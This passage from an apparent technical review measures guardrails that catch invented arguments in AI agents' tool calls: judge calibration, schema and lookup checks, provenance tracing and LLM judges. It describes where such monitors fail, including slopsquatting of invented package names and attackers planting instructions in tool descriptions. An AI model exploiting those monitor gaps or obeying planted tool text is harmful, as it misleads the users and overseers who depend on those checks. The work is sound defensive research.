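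On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, they aimed to stop at most 40% of successful runs. Applying the 40% threshold to the raw score at every step stopped 60% of successful runs. Their method stopped 31%, and caught 78% of failing runs, compared with 84% for the raw scores. Recalibrating the scores to match real success rates didn't reliably fix the problem, because a score can be right on average at each step and still dip below the threshold at some point in a long run. A target of 40% is far too loose for an office agent, though. They also define a false alarm as stopping a run that would have ended with the right answer. That isn't quite the same as flagging a sound call, because an agent can invent something and still recover.

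Recall also depends on the unit. Where Shan and colleagues found hallucinated calls in coding runs, there were five per affected run on average. If the example detector's chance of catching each of five inventions didn't depend on whether it caught the others, it would catch at least one 91% of the time and all five less than 1% of the time. A paper could report either figure as "recall per run". The higher figure matters if a single flag ends the run, and the lower one matters if the agent continues after each block.

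Priya's three calls show how much the base rate depends on the unit counted. They contain 14 values, counting each recipient separately. Five are invented: Sofia, Dana, and the title, owner and due date of the training task (assuming that "normal" priority and the polite opening of the email are acceptable). The base rate is 36% by value, 67% by call and 100% by run. The unit can also change whether a verdict is right. Suppose a check flags the email only because of its subject line, which is not invented. This is a correct catch when counted by call, because the email does contain inventions, but one false alarm and two misses when counted by value.

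The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of arguments in a call. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of sound arguments, a sound call with eight arguments has a 7.7% chance of at least one false alarm, and a run of 50 such calls has a 98% chance, again assuming independence. A detector with a 1% false positive rate per argument may therefore be more disruptive than one with a 5% rate per call. Converting between the two rates requires knowing how many arguments each call has and roughly how the errors cluster, and published results often report neither.

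### What a wrong verdict costs

Where to set the threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a particular call is invented, given everything the check has found. Passing the call has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, where $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of letting an invention through. Stopping it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{block}}$, where $C_{\text{block}}$ is the cost of stopping a sound call. Stopping is cheaper when

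$$p > \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The first example is a task in the tracker, which anyone can delete. Suppose a needless block takes two minutes of Priya's time, and an invented task takes Tom three minutes to query and remove. The threshold for blocking is then 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. At a base rate of 2%, a call flagged by the example detector has a 44% chance of being invented, so blocking it is barely worthwhile. At a base rate of 1%, the chance is 28%, and the team would do better to let the task through and log the flag.

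An email to an outside lawyer can't be unsent. Suppose a needless block still wastes two minutes, but copying a lawyer by mistake takes five hours to explain. The threshold falls to 2/302, or about 0.7%. Even the calls that the detector passes are now too risky, because 1,226 of those 98,246, or 1.2%, are invented. Priya should therefore confirm every such email, whether or not the detector flags it. To be useful here, the detector would need a recall of about 68% at the same false-positive rate, which would bring the share of invented calls among those it passes down to the threshold.

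The same rule applies to a detector's score. Combining it with the odds formula, the check should stop a call with score $s$ when

$$\frac{\Pr(s \mid \text{invented})}{\Pr(s \mid \text{sound})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

For the task, the right-hand side is about 33, so the check should stop the call only if the score is at least 33 times as common among inventions as among sound calls. For the email, it is about 0.33, so the check should stop the call even if the score is mild evidence that the call is sound. A single threshold for all of an agent's tools is therefore hard to justify.

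The score can be used as $p$ only after someone has checked it against outcomes. Ravikumar asked four language models to rate their confidence in each recommended title from 0 to 100. Their average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 across three catalogues, while the share of titles that were in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. Anyone who treated those ratings as probabilities would have set the wrong threshold in almost every case.

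The choice between two detectors also depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do. Collot and colleagues describe two judges tested on 1,000 items, 83 of which were violations. Judge A caught 63 and wrongly flagged 133 sound items. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has the higher F1, but A has the higher balanced accuracy. As a guardrail, A is better if a miss does more than four times as much harm as a needless block, because A makes 16 extra catches and 64 extra false alarms. By that standard, B is better for Priya's tasks and A for her emails. The threshold would be higher at a lower base rate, because A would make fewer extra catches for each extra false alarm.

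The formula leaves out reviewer capacity, which Kim and colleagues add to the base rate and the costs because somebody has to look at each flag. If one person reviews all 1,754 flags in the example at two minutes each, the work takes 58 hours, and that person may well start approving them without reading them.

### What a small test can show

Suppose a team tries its check on four sound items and sees no false alarms. If the true false-positive rate is $F$, the probability of this happening is $(1-F)^4$. Even at a rate of 53% that is still about 5%, so at 95% confidence the result only rules out rates above about 53%. In general, with no false alarms among $n$ sound items, the upper limit is

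$$F_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is close to $3/n$ once $n$ is above 30 or so. Test sets this small do occur, even in reports on guardrails in production.

| Sound items, none flagged | Highest rate compatible with this at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The usual textbook error bar, $1.96\sqrt{\hat F(1-\hat F)/n}$, where $\hat F$ is the observed rate, is zero when $\hat F$ is zero, so it can't show how uncertain that rate is. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found by simulation that such intervals are too narrow even with 100 items, where a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For zero out of four, the Wilson interval reaches 49%. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval reaches 60%, because it reserves half of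 its 5% error for the lower bound.

The 1% false-alarm rate in the running example has the same weakness. The test set had 303 calls, and about 197 of them counted as not invented, so 1% means about two false alarms. Two out of 197 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%. With a base rate of 2% and recall fixed at 38.7%, a 1% false-alarm rate gives a precision of 44%, but the true precision could be anywhere from 18% to 87%.

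Drawing several calls from the same run makes the estimate less certain. If a test takes $m$ calls from each run and the correlation between verdicts within a run is $\rho$, then $n$ calls carry about as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With 300 sound calls from ten runs and a correlation of 0.2, that is 44. If the detector flagged none of the 300, the test would support a false-alarm rate "below 7%", not "below 1%". Bowyer and colleagues show that the standard adjustment for clustering also fails in small samples, and instead use a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster. For most teams, it is simpler to draw fewer calls from each run and use more runs.

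### When the labels come from an imperfect judge

The examples so far have assumed correct labels. Reading 100,000 calls by hand is too much work, so a team may have an LLM judge label them instead. Suppose the judge catches 90% of invented calls and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, which would be quite good. It would flag 1,800 of the 2,000 invented calls and 4,900 of the 98,000 sound ones, so the measured rate of invented calls would be 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%.

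Rogan and Gladen worked out the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let $p$ now be the share of calls that the judge flags, $q_1$ its recall and $q_0$ its specificity, which is one minus its false-positive rate. Then

$$p = q_1\pi + (1-q_0)(1-\pi)$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 − 1), or 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in $q_0$ and $q_1$. Both have to be estimated from a calibration set that people have labelled in addition to the judge.

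A judge's mistakes do even more damage when the team uses the judge's labels to test a detector. Most of the 6,700 calls that the judge labels as invented are false alarms. If the detector's errors are unrelated to the judge's, the detector flags only about 746 of those calls, so its recall appears to be 11% instead of 38.7%. The measured false-positive rate barely changes, from 1.0% to 1.1%.

The correction can fix this if the team applies it separately to the calls the detector flagged and the calls it passed. The judge labels 42.5% of the flagged calls as invented, which corrects to 44.1%. For the passed calls, 6.1% corrects to 1.2%. Multiplying the corrected rates by the group sizes recovers the 774 catches and 1,226 misses. But this assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the detector's. If both are language models and both accept the same invented date because it is plausible,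 the judge will count the detector's misses as sound calls, and the estimate of the detector's recall will be too high.

Most of the labelling effort should go into sound calls. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as approximately

$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\pi^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of calls the judge labels and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of sound and invented calls in the calibration set. When $\pi$ is 2%, the term with $m_1$ almost vanishes. In the example, the best split is about 36 sound calls for each invented one. Even 100 sound calls are too few. If the judge flags five of them, its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 11%, and the corrected rate of invention anywhere from zero to almost 6%.

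The formula can also return impossible values. If the estimated false-positive rate is higher than the share of calls the judge flags, the corrected rate is negative. Ravikumar had only three labelled titles from outside the film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a judge to find review comments that make similar points, sets negative results to zero. A zero obtained this way means that the judge was too crude to measure the rate, which may not be zero.

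A weak judge is a more serious problem because the formula's denominator is Youden's J, which approaches zero as the judge approaches guessing. Dividing by a number near zero magnifies every error in the inputs. Correction also requires the judge's error rates to be the same on the calibration set and the new data, although the base rate can differ between the two, as Lee and colleagues show.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared calibration can make the comparison between them less accurate. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 against 0.38, and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that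 excluded zero. On mathematics questions, the judge's J did not differ significantly between the models, but the shared correction still produced a difference of 8.9 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, when the true difference was 0.3.

A team that compares an agent with and without a guardrail could easily make this mistake by using the same calibration for both versions. The guardrail removes the obvious inventions, so the ones that remain are probably harder for the judge to detect too. The judge's recall will then be lower on the guarded agent, and the shared calibration will exaggerate the improvement. It is safer to label a separate sample for each version.

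With such samples, Fiedler generally got better results from a different estimator, PPI++. It starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust for the difference between that sample and the rest of the data. When the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In the biology comparison, PPI++ at least got the direction right, though it put Gemma 14.9 points ahead instead of 4.8. PPI++ requires the human-labelled sample to have the same base rate as the traffic it represents. Adding extra inventions to a calibration set, so that annotators don't have to read a hundred calls to find each one, would therefore bias the estimate. The Rogan–Gladen correction can handle such a set if the judge's error rates are the same on it as on the traffic.

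## Tests of rule-based checks against source data

The simplest guardrails use ordinary code to compare a tool call with data. Their mistakes are easier to study than a language model's because the same call and data always produce the same verdict, and anyone can read the rule and work out what it will miss. We can do this for Priya's three calls without running an experiment.

### Schema validation

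A schema validator compares a call with the tool's formal description. *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment in which agents can try out tool calls, uses a typical set of tests. They check that every required field is present, that the call has no fields that the schema lacks, and that each value has the right type and fits any declared numeric limits, list of options or text pattern. All 14 values in Priya's calls pass these tests.

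Pan's *The Hallucinated Tool Argument That Passed Schema Validation* describes an agent that looks up order ORD-739241, which does not exist. The call is valid because the ID matches the schema's format of three letters, a dash and six digits. The tool returns an error, and the agent tries ORD-739242 and then ORD-739243. These IDs also match the format, so a dashboard that counts schema failures shows nothing wrong.

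A schema check can therefore have high published accuracy and still miss most inventions. Amos, Emmanuel and Chukwuemeka (2025), in *A Middleware System for Detecting and Mitigating Unsafe Tool Use*, report 98% accuracy on 100 test scenarios for HGuard, which sits between an agent and its tools. HGuard checks that the tool exists, that the arguments fit its schema and that the call obeys policies written by the developer. They use "parameter hallucination" to mean a schema violation, such as a missing field or a value of the wrong type. An invented value in the right format doesn't violate the schema, so HGuard would stop the email to Sofia only if a policy forbade it.

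The figures are also inconsistent. The test set has 42 valid calls and 58 faulty ones, but the results by category add up to 68 faulty ones, of which HGuard handled 66 correctly. The reported false-positive rate of 1.8% is impossible with 42 valid calls, because a single false alarm would be 2.4%. A recall of 94.7% means that HGuard missed 5.3% of faulty calls, yet the same table gives a false-negative rate of 2.1%. An accuracy of 98% on 100 cases allows only two errors, and the two misses account for both. But a precision of 96% implies two or three false alarms as well. Perhaps the numbers come from different versions of the test set.

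Even if the 98% is right and HGuard stopped none of the 42 valid calls, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 6.9%, at 95% confidence. The researchers built the scenarios themselves and don't report who labelled them or how often such faults occur in real traffic. More scenarios of the same kind wouldn't help much. HGuard doesn't use the full conversation, so it can't check a recipient against the user's request.

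### Existence lookups

Pan proposes looking the value up before the tool runs, usually in the database that the tool would query. If the lookup fails, the application sends the agent a message that the order doesn't exist, along with near matches from the real data and an instruction to ask the user. In Priya's case, the lookup flags Sofia but passes Dana and the training task, whose owner is a real colleague. Listing near matches is risky because the agent could pick one without asking and so choose a real recipient whom nobody requested.

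Shan and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind of rule on StateMirror, their detector for coding agents. StateMirror uses four steps to look for false assumptions about the workspace before a call runs.

1. It puts the action into a common form, with the command, its parameters and the working directory. If the command runs a Python script, StateMirror also reads the script.
2. It extracts the conditions that the action assumes. For Python code, it parses the program into a tree that represents its structure and looks for imports and file operations. The line `from dvc import DVC` gives two conditions, that a module `dvc` can be imported and that it defines `DVC`. The conditions depend on the operation, so reading a file requires the file to exist, while creating one generally requires only its parent folder.
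3. It tests each condition against the live environment without running the action or changing anything. For the import, it finds the `dvc` package but no definition of `DVC` in the package's main file.
4. It reports every false condition as a warning that names the mismatch.

The same procedure catches misused tools. One agent wrote `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` to search lines 100 to 1200, but the tool reads its second argument as a file name. StateMirror looked for a file called "100" and found none.

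StateMirror lets uncertain cases pass at two points. If it can't determine a value without running the code, such as a path that the program builds at runtime, it drops the condition. If it has a condition but can't determine whether it holds, it lets the condition pass and records the uncertainty. This reduces false alarms but lowers recall.

### The StateMirror benchmark

For the test, Shan and colleagues searched failed runs of four coding agents for error messages and found 2,687 candidate actions. Annotators labelled each one as hallucinated or not. The researchers rebuilt the workspace as it stood before each action by replaying the agent's earlier edits, and hid the outcome from the detectors. They dropped 12 cases they couldn't rebuild and 167 in which the supposedly false condition turned out to be true. That left 2,508 actions from 1,197 runs; 1,401 of the actions were hallucinated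 and 1,107 were not.

They compared StateMirror with three language models acting as judges, a linter (a program that looks for local mistakes in code, such as undefined names), and a version of StateMirror that flags every condition it extracts without testing any. The table adds a check that flags everything, as well as false-positive rates calculated from their counts.

| Check | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
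|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 72.2% | 5.8% | 94.0% | 0.817 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus as judge | 53.5% | 29.8% | 69.4% | 0.604 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol as judge | 54.2% | 38.6% | 64.0% | 0.587 |
| Kimi K3 as judge | 44.5% | 16.7% | 77.1% | 0.565 |
| Linter | 2.5% | 11.8% | 21.1% | 0.045 |
| StateMirror without the tests | 97.9% | 89.9% | 57.9% | 0.728 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 55.9% | 0.717 |

All three judges flag hallucinated actions more often than sound ones, but each has a lower F1 than a check that flags everything, because more than half the actions are hallucinated. The paper's headline is that StateMirror beats the best judge by 35% in F1, but the stronger evidence for StateMirror is that it catches more hallucinated actions than any judge, with about a third of the false alarms of the most cautious judge.

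The comparison also favors StateMirror, which could open the files, while the judges received only a condensed description of the repository. A model that has only a summary must guess whether `dvc` defines `DVC`. A judge that could list folders and read files would presumably do much better, so the experiment is better evidence for giving a checker access to the data than for preferring code to language models.

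Such a judge would still be slow. StateMirror took a median of 1.50 ms per action, compared with 17.73 s for Qwen3.7 Plus, and used no tokens. One in twenty of its checks took over 307 ms, and the longest took 11.73 s, which is still less time than any of the judges typically took.

If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, precision would fall from 94% to about 52% at the 7.9% base rate in the logs. That estimate is probably too low, because every sound action in the benchmark had produced an error message for some other reason, whereas most calls in ordinary use work and are easier to recognise as sound. When Shan and colleagues ran StateMirror alongside a live agent, 46 of its 50 warnings preceded an actual failure.

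They also tested it on actions from successful runs, where it had a precision of 98.9% and a recall of 53.2%. The precision is less impressive than it looks because this set had 823 hallucinated actions and only 43 sound ones, so flagging every action would give a precision of 95%. The published figures imply about five false alarms among the 43 sound actions, a rate of roughly 12%.

### What StateMirror misses

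| Type of false assumption | Hallucinated actions | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Module or package can be imported | 785 | 70.3% |
| File or folder exists | 311 | 73.6% |
| Module defines a name | 243 | 80.2% |
| Call fits the tool's schema or state | 49 | 69.4% |
| Environment is as expected | 13 | 7.7% |

Recall is similar across all the common types because most misses have the same cause. In 288 of the 390 missed actions, StateMirror never extracted the relevant condition or couldn't reconstruct the file that contained it. For example, an assumption may be in an argument to a library function or in a command-line option that the extractor doesn't handle. Only 13 misses trace back to the step that tests conditions.

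Searching further into the repository doesn't help much. When StateMirror also followed imports two levels further, it caught eight more hallucinated actions but raised eleven more false alarms. False alarms mostly come from files that an action creates while it runs, text that only looks like a path, and temporary states that the reconstruction couldn't reproduce.

Recall was also higher on SWE-agent (86%) than on the other three agents together (65%). Shan and colleagues had studied SWE-agent's logs when choosing which conditions to check. A team that adopts such a detector for its own agent should probably expect recall closer to 65% until it writes extractors for its own tools.

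Other rule-based detectors also depend on extraction. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a deterministic verifier compares chemical claims with reference data. It has the best recall where it can reliably extract the value from the text. On formation energies, where it often can't, it caught 31% of errors, against 67% for a method that asks the model the same question eight times and looks for disagreement. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tests a rule for spotting agents that report results from a tool they never called. An LLM judge also flagged 96.4% of the cases the rule flagged, but the rule caught 66.3% of the cases the judge flagged. Nobody has yet checked the judge's labels by hand.

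The StateMirror benchmark suits rules unusually well because a rule can check the file system for a definite answer on whether a file exists. In Dana's case, a developer would have to replace the condition "recipient exists" with "recipient is someone Priya meant", which no read-only test can check. As in the log study, only actions that had produced an error became candidates, so the 72% recall doesn't cover inventions that never cause one.

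### When an invented name starts to exist

Even when a check can tell for certain whether something exists, the answer can change later. Programmers install software packages by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and anyone can register a free name. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered `react-codeshift`, a name that a language model had apparently made up by merging two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. By then the name had spread to 237 code repositories through machine-written instructions for agents, and agents were trying to install it every day, according to TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained*. Looking up the name in npm would have stopped these installs only until Eriksen registered it. An attacker could have registered it with malicious code, a trick known as slopsquatting.

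Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, has the most current figures. He gave 39,969 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist at the time, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models. About six months later, 25 of 2,282 distinct invented names had appeared in a registry, at least one of them with malware. A registry lookup would by then have missed about 1% of these names. That share is small, but an attacker would prefer to register the names that models repeat.

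At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had hosted malware before Churilov's test. For 13 of them, npm had removed the malware but kept a placeholder under the name, so a check that only tests whether a name exists would pass them.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) suggests a much larger gap. A classifier flagged 179 package names from coding models that run on a user's own computer, and about half already existed on PyPI. The most frequent of these was `pil`, although the real project is called Pillow. The classifier flagged the existing packages because their metadata looked suspicious, so some may be legitimate. The result doesn't conflict with Churilov's 1%, because he counts a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model wrote it. His rate therefore excludes made-up names that happen to match existing packages.

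Lookups also raise false alarms when the list is out of date or when one thing has two names. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper compared names with package lists from 2025. When he checked the live registries and corrected for naming, every model's rate of invented names fell by about a fifth. Of the 1,394 mentions he had first counted as invented for Claude Haiku 4.5, 51 referred to packages that did exist, and 189 were correct imports of modules whose names differ from their packages' names. A check against an office contact list would raise the same false alarms if the list lacked a colleague who joined last week or stored Tom as "Thomas".

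### Approved-recipient lists

An approved list closes the registration loophole, because creating a package or an email address doesn't add it to the list. Nylas, an email software company, publishes sample code for such a check. Before an agent's email is sent, the code checks the domain (the part after the @) of each address in the to, cc and bcc fields, and rejects the whole message if any domain isn't on a short list.

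Suppose Priya's firm approves its own domain and the client's. The check stops the email because Dana's address is at the outside lawyers' domain. It would allow Sofia's address, which the agent invented, because it uses the client's real domain. The contact lookup does the opposite. A list of approved domains stops an invented address only if the agent also gets the domain wrong, and an agent that imitates existing addresses usually gets it right. Nylas nevertheless suggests that the list stops hallucinated addresses.

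Checking against a list of full addresses also catches Sofia, but it catches Dana only if the firm doesn't email her on other business. If Priya writes to the lawyers every month, Dana is on the list, and the check passes her on every email, including this one. Nylas acknowledges the problem of "a correct domain on the wrong person" and recommends a trial period of at least 14 days in which the application sends nothing but records the intended recipients for someone to audit. At ten emails a day, a 14-day trial would cover 140 emails. Even if none had a wrong recipient, that would rule out only error rates above about 2%.

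The opposite error, rejecting a valid email, also depends on the list. Nearly every valid email from a sales agent that writes to strangers would fail the check, and Nylas advises against using the method for such agents. Nylas gives no measured error rates, and one firm's rates would be of little use to another because they depend mostly on each firm's list.

Nylas has a better rule for replies, in which the application takes the recipients from the message the agent is answering and ignores any the agent proposes. The list then comes from the task instead of the firm's general contacts. Priya's email is not a reply, but her request defines a group, the client team, that a check could use in the same way.

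### Tracing a value to its source

A tracing check looks for where a value came from, but it can't treat every argument alike. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes arguments that should come from the context, such as a recipient, from those the agent is supposed to write, such as the body of an email. It also allows derived values. If a user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, a payment of $1,700 is supported even though that number appears nowhere in the context.

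She and colleagues use a language model to do the tracing. Much of it can be ordinary code, as in this sketch:

```
trace(value, field, request, results):
    if field.is_free_text:                  # email body, task title
        return NOT_CHECKED
    v = normalise(value, field.kind, today)

    # the agent's own earlier text is never a source
    for source in field.allowed_sources(request, results):
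        for item in find_items(source, field.kind):
            if normalise(item, field.kind, source.date) == v:
                return COPIED, source

    for rule in field.derivations:          # e.g. months * monthly rent
        for inputs in rule.find_inputs(request, results):
            if normalise(rule.compute(inputs), field.kind, today) == v:
                return DERIVED, inputs

    if value == field.default:              # priority "normal"
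        return DEFAULT
    return UNTRACED

normalise(x, kind, written_on):
    person: ignore case, accents and titles; if exactly one contact
            matches, return that contact's address, otherwise return x
    date:   read "Friday" as the next Friday after written_on;
            return YYYY-MM-DD
    amount: remove separators; return the number and the currency
```

The results of these checks depend on how they match values. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar rules to sort argument values by origin. A number counts as found only if it doesn't touch another digit, a letter or a decimal point, so 10 doesn't match 2010 or 10.5. Strings shorter than four characters must also stand alone. *TwinCheck* (2026) requires each new value in a model's replacement for a suspect call to occur in the evidence, but it exempts true-or-false values because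 they have no distinctive text to find.

A check needs tighter limits on calculated values than on copied ones. If it accepted any sum or product of two numbers in the source data, ten numbers would form 45 pairs and produce up to 90 results that an invented amount could match by accident. A developer therefore has to list the permitted calculations for each field. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) uses a similar sequence, starting with exact matches in the user's input, then moving to tool results and then to transformed values. If an argument's origin is still ambiguous, the method treats the argument as untrusted when it controls what the tool may do, and otherwise passes it to a language model.

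In Priya's calls, the check traces 2026-12-04 to Tom's "Friday" but can't trace Sofia. It also can't trace the training task's due date, 2026-12-11, which nobody mentioned. A looser rule that accepted any Friday would pass that date, since it is also a Friday. The task's owner passes because Tom speaks in the transcript, and the title is free text, so only the date reveals the problem. If the agent had left the date blank or reused 4 December, the check would have passed a task nobody had agreed to.

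Dana's case shows why the sketch limits the sources for each field. If any tool result could support any argument, her address would pass, because it is in the contact list that the agent fetched. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) deals with such accidental matches by tracing the intermediate facts as well as the value. For Elena, the chain runs from Priya's words "client team" to the group of that name and then to Elena's address. Dana's address leads back to the group "Outside lawyers", which the request doesn't mention. Code can follow this chain because Priya's words match the label in the contact list. If Priya had written "the Harbour people", the check would have stopped all her recipients, including Elena.

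| Check | Sofia | Dana | Training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Contact lookup | Caught | Passes | Passes |
| Approved domains | Passes | Caught | Not covered |
| Approved addresses | Caught | Caught, unless the firm has approved her | Not covered |
| Tracing to any source | Caught | Passes | Caught by its date |
| Tracing with sources limited by field | Caught | Caught | Caught by its date |

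Ma and colleagues built their matching rules to study LLM judges, but their counts also show how well tracing would work by itself. One of their test sets, ComplexFuncBench, contains multi-step tasks such as booking travel, and its wrong values came from real models. After normalisation, 747 of the 999 wrong values and 462 of the 1,639 correct ones matched nothing in the request or earlier tool results. Flagging every unmatched value would therefore give a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 28%. If 2% of values were wrong, only about one flag in twenty would be correct.

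These labels record whether a value was correct, not whether it was supported, so some of the 462 may be lucky guesses. Many are probably valid inferences, and adding rules for common derivations would stop the check from flagging some of those. The 252 wrong values that the check would pass are more like the Dana example, since each appears somewhere in the history but is wrong for that argument. On FinTrace, a set of financial queries, the same calculation gives a similar false-positive rate of 29% and a recall of roughly 94%. That recall is inflated because Ma and colleagues created the wrong values by shifting dates and swapping company codes, which tends to produce values that don't appear in the history.

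The check also wrongly flags more correct values when it reads a shortened history. Developers often shorten old tool results to save tokens, and the judges' standard input in this study kept only the first 1,000 characters of each result. On ComplexFuncBench, another 279 correct values appeared only in the removed text, so a tracing check with the same input would wrongly flag about 45% of correct values instead of 28%. Code can search the full history with very little computation, so there is little reason to shorten the check's input.

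A false-positive rate of 28% is still far too high for blocking, so tracing is more useful for deciding which values need a closer look. With the ComplexFuncBench rates and a base rate of 2%, it would clear about 71% of values, 0.7% of which would be wrong, and leave the other 29% for a slower check or a question to the user.

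## Tests of language models as judges of tool calls

Values that a tracing check can't clear often need interpretation. A language model can work out that "the Harbour people" means the client team, or that Elena was only musing about training, so many teams have a second model judge the agent's calls. But this makes the false-positive rate depend on the choice of model, the information it receives and the wording of the question.

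### What a judge sees and returns

Strands Agents' *Tool Parameter Accuracy Evaluator* describes one of the simplest designs, an evaluator that comes with a toolkit for building and testing agents. The evaluator reviews each tool call in four steps.

1. The software collects the list of available tools, all earlier messages and tool results, and the call under review with all its values.
2. It asks the judge whether the values faithfully use information from that history.
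3. The judge writes out its reasoning and answers "Yes" or "No".
4. The software converts "Yes" to 1.0, which passes, and "No" to 0.0, which fails.

For Priya's email, a condensed version of the input and a good answer might look like this:

In one example, a user asks an agent to send the meeting notes to the client team and log the follow-ups. The history contains a contact list of four people, with their groups, and a four-line transcript. The agent has two tools, `send_email(to, cc, subject, body)` and `create_task(...)`. It calls `send_email` with Elena, Marcus and Sofia in the `to` field and Dana in the `cc` field. The judge is asked whether every value in the call comes from the request or the history.

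answer:    No
reason:    sofia.marin@harbourfoods.example is not in the contact list.
```

The single "No" covers four recipients, a subject and a body, so the judge may never have checked Dana. If the agent removes Sofia and tries again, the judge may well approve the email with Dana still copied.

A yes-or-no answer also leaves the developer no threshold to adjust. Where the software can read the model's probabilities for the two answers, it can compute a score instead:

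$$s = \frac{P(\text{No})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Strands runs its evaluator on recorded sessions, after the agent has acted, although the same prompt could run before each call. The documentation gives no accuracy figures. It warns that verdicts on the same case can vary between runs, and advises running the judge several times and combining the results.

SPARC, from IBM Research, checks a tool call before it takes effect. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes its three layers. First, ordinary code checks the call against the tool's schema. One or more language models then judge whether the agent chose a suitable function, whether the values are grounded or hallucinated, whether they match the expected format, and whether the agent has skipped a prerequisite. The third layer converts dates, currencies and units into the form the tool expects.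 If SPARC rejects the call, it returns the reason and a suggested correction to the agent.

Asking separate questions makes a rejection easier to understand, but each question adds another chance for a false alarm, as each extra argument in a call does. SPARC's faster setting uses only two questions, one about hallucinated values and one about whether the call respects the constraints on the agent.

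The sample code in Agent Lifecycle Toolkit's *SPARC* has a useful test case. The user asks for an email to team@company.com, but the agent addresses it to teams@company.com, so a judge has to notice one extra letter. The agent also writes in the email that the meeting is "tomorrow", which nobody in the sample conversation said.

### Which class is "positive"?

In Strands, a positive verdict means a good call, so a valid value that the judge marks as wrong is a "false negative". Most work on detectors would call this a false positive. The SPARC documentation doesn't define "positive" for its scores, and their meaning depends heavily on that definition.

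In a test on 1,500 requests, each paired with a correct and an incorrect call, SPARC had a true-positive rate of 84.3% and a true-negative rate of 91.9%. Two further tests used calls that an IBM model had generated on BFCL, a common benchmark for function calling. The documentation reports accuracy, precision and recall for these tests, and readers can calculate the missing rates from those figures.

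| Test | If "positive" means a faulty call | If "positive" means a sound call |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 pairs | Recall 84%, false-positive rate 8% | Recall 92%, false-positive rate 16% |
| BFCL, single-turn | Recall 77%, false-positive rate 8% | Recall 92%, false-positive rate 24% |
| BFCL, multi-turn | Recall 91%, false-positive rate about 49% | Recall about 51%, false-positive rate 10% |

The text praises SPARC for finding "problematic tool calls", which supports the reading in the left-hand column. On that reading, SPARC stopped about half of the sound calls in the multi-turn test, the one closest to an agent's ordinary work. The published precision of 94.4% doesn't reflect this because about 90% of the calls were faulty. On the other reading, about 90% were sound and SPARC missed half of the faulty ones. On either reading, a check that gave every call the same verdict could have been right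 about 90% of the time, while SPARC's accuracy was 86.6%.

The paired test's results are more encouraging. With its rates and a base rate of 2%, about 17% of flags would be correct on the first reading and 11% on the second. But the test labels calls as correct or incorrect, so its labels also cover faults other than invented values.

### How wording moves the false-positive rate

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Tool-Guard, which protects agents from attackers who hide instructions in a tool's description. Its parameter judge is deliberately lenient. The judge receives the request, the steps approved so far, earlier tool results and the proposed call, but not the tool descriptions, since an attacker may have written them.

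Under the prompt, the judge should accept values from the request or earlier results, computed values and reasonable defaults. A recipient who appears in earlier results is not suspicious. The judge should answer "not suspicious" by default and "only flag if parameters contain clear attacker patterns". Dana therefore passes, because the agent fetched her address with the contact list. Sofia probably passes too, since her address looks like any other client's. But the question at the end of the input defines "suspicious" as not grounded in the request or results, and under that definition the judge would flag Sofia. The verdict on her depends on which instruction the model gives more weight.

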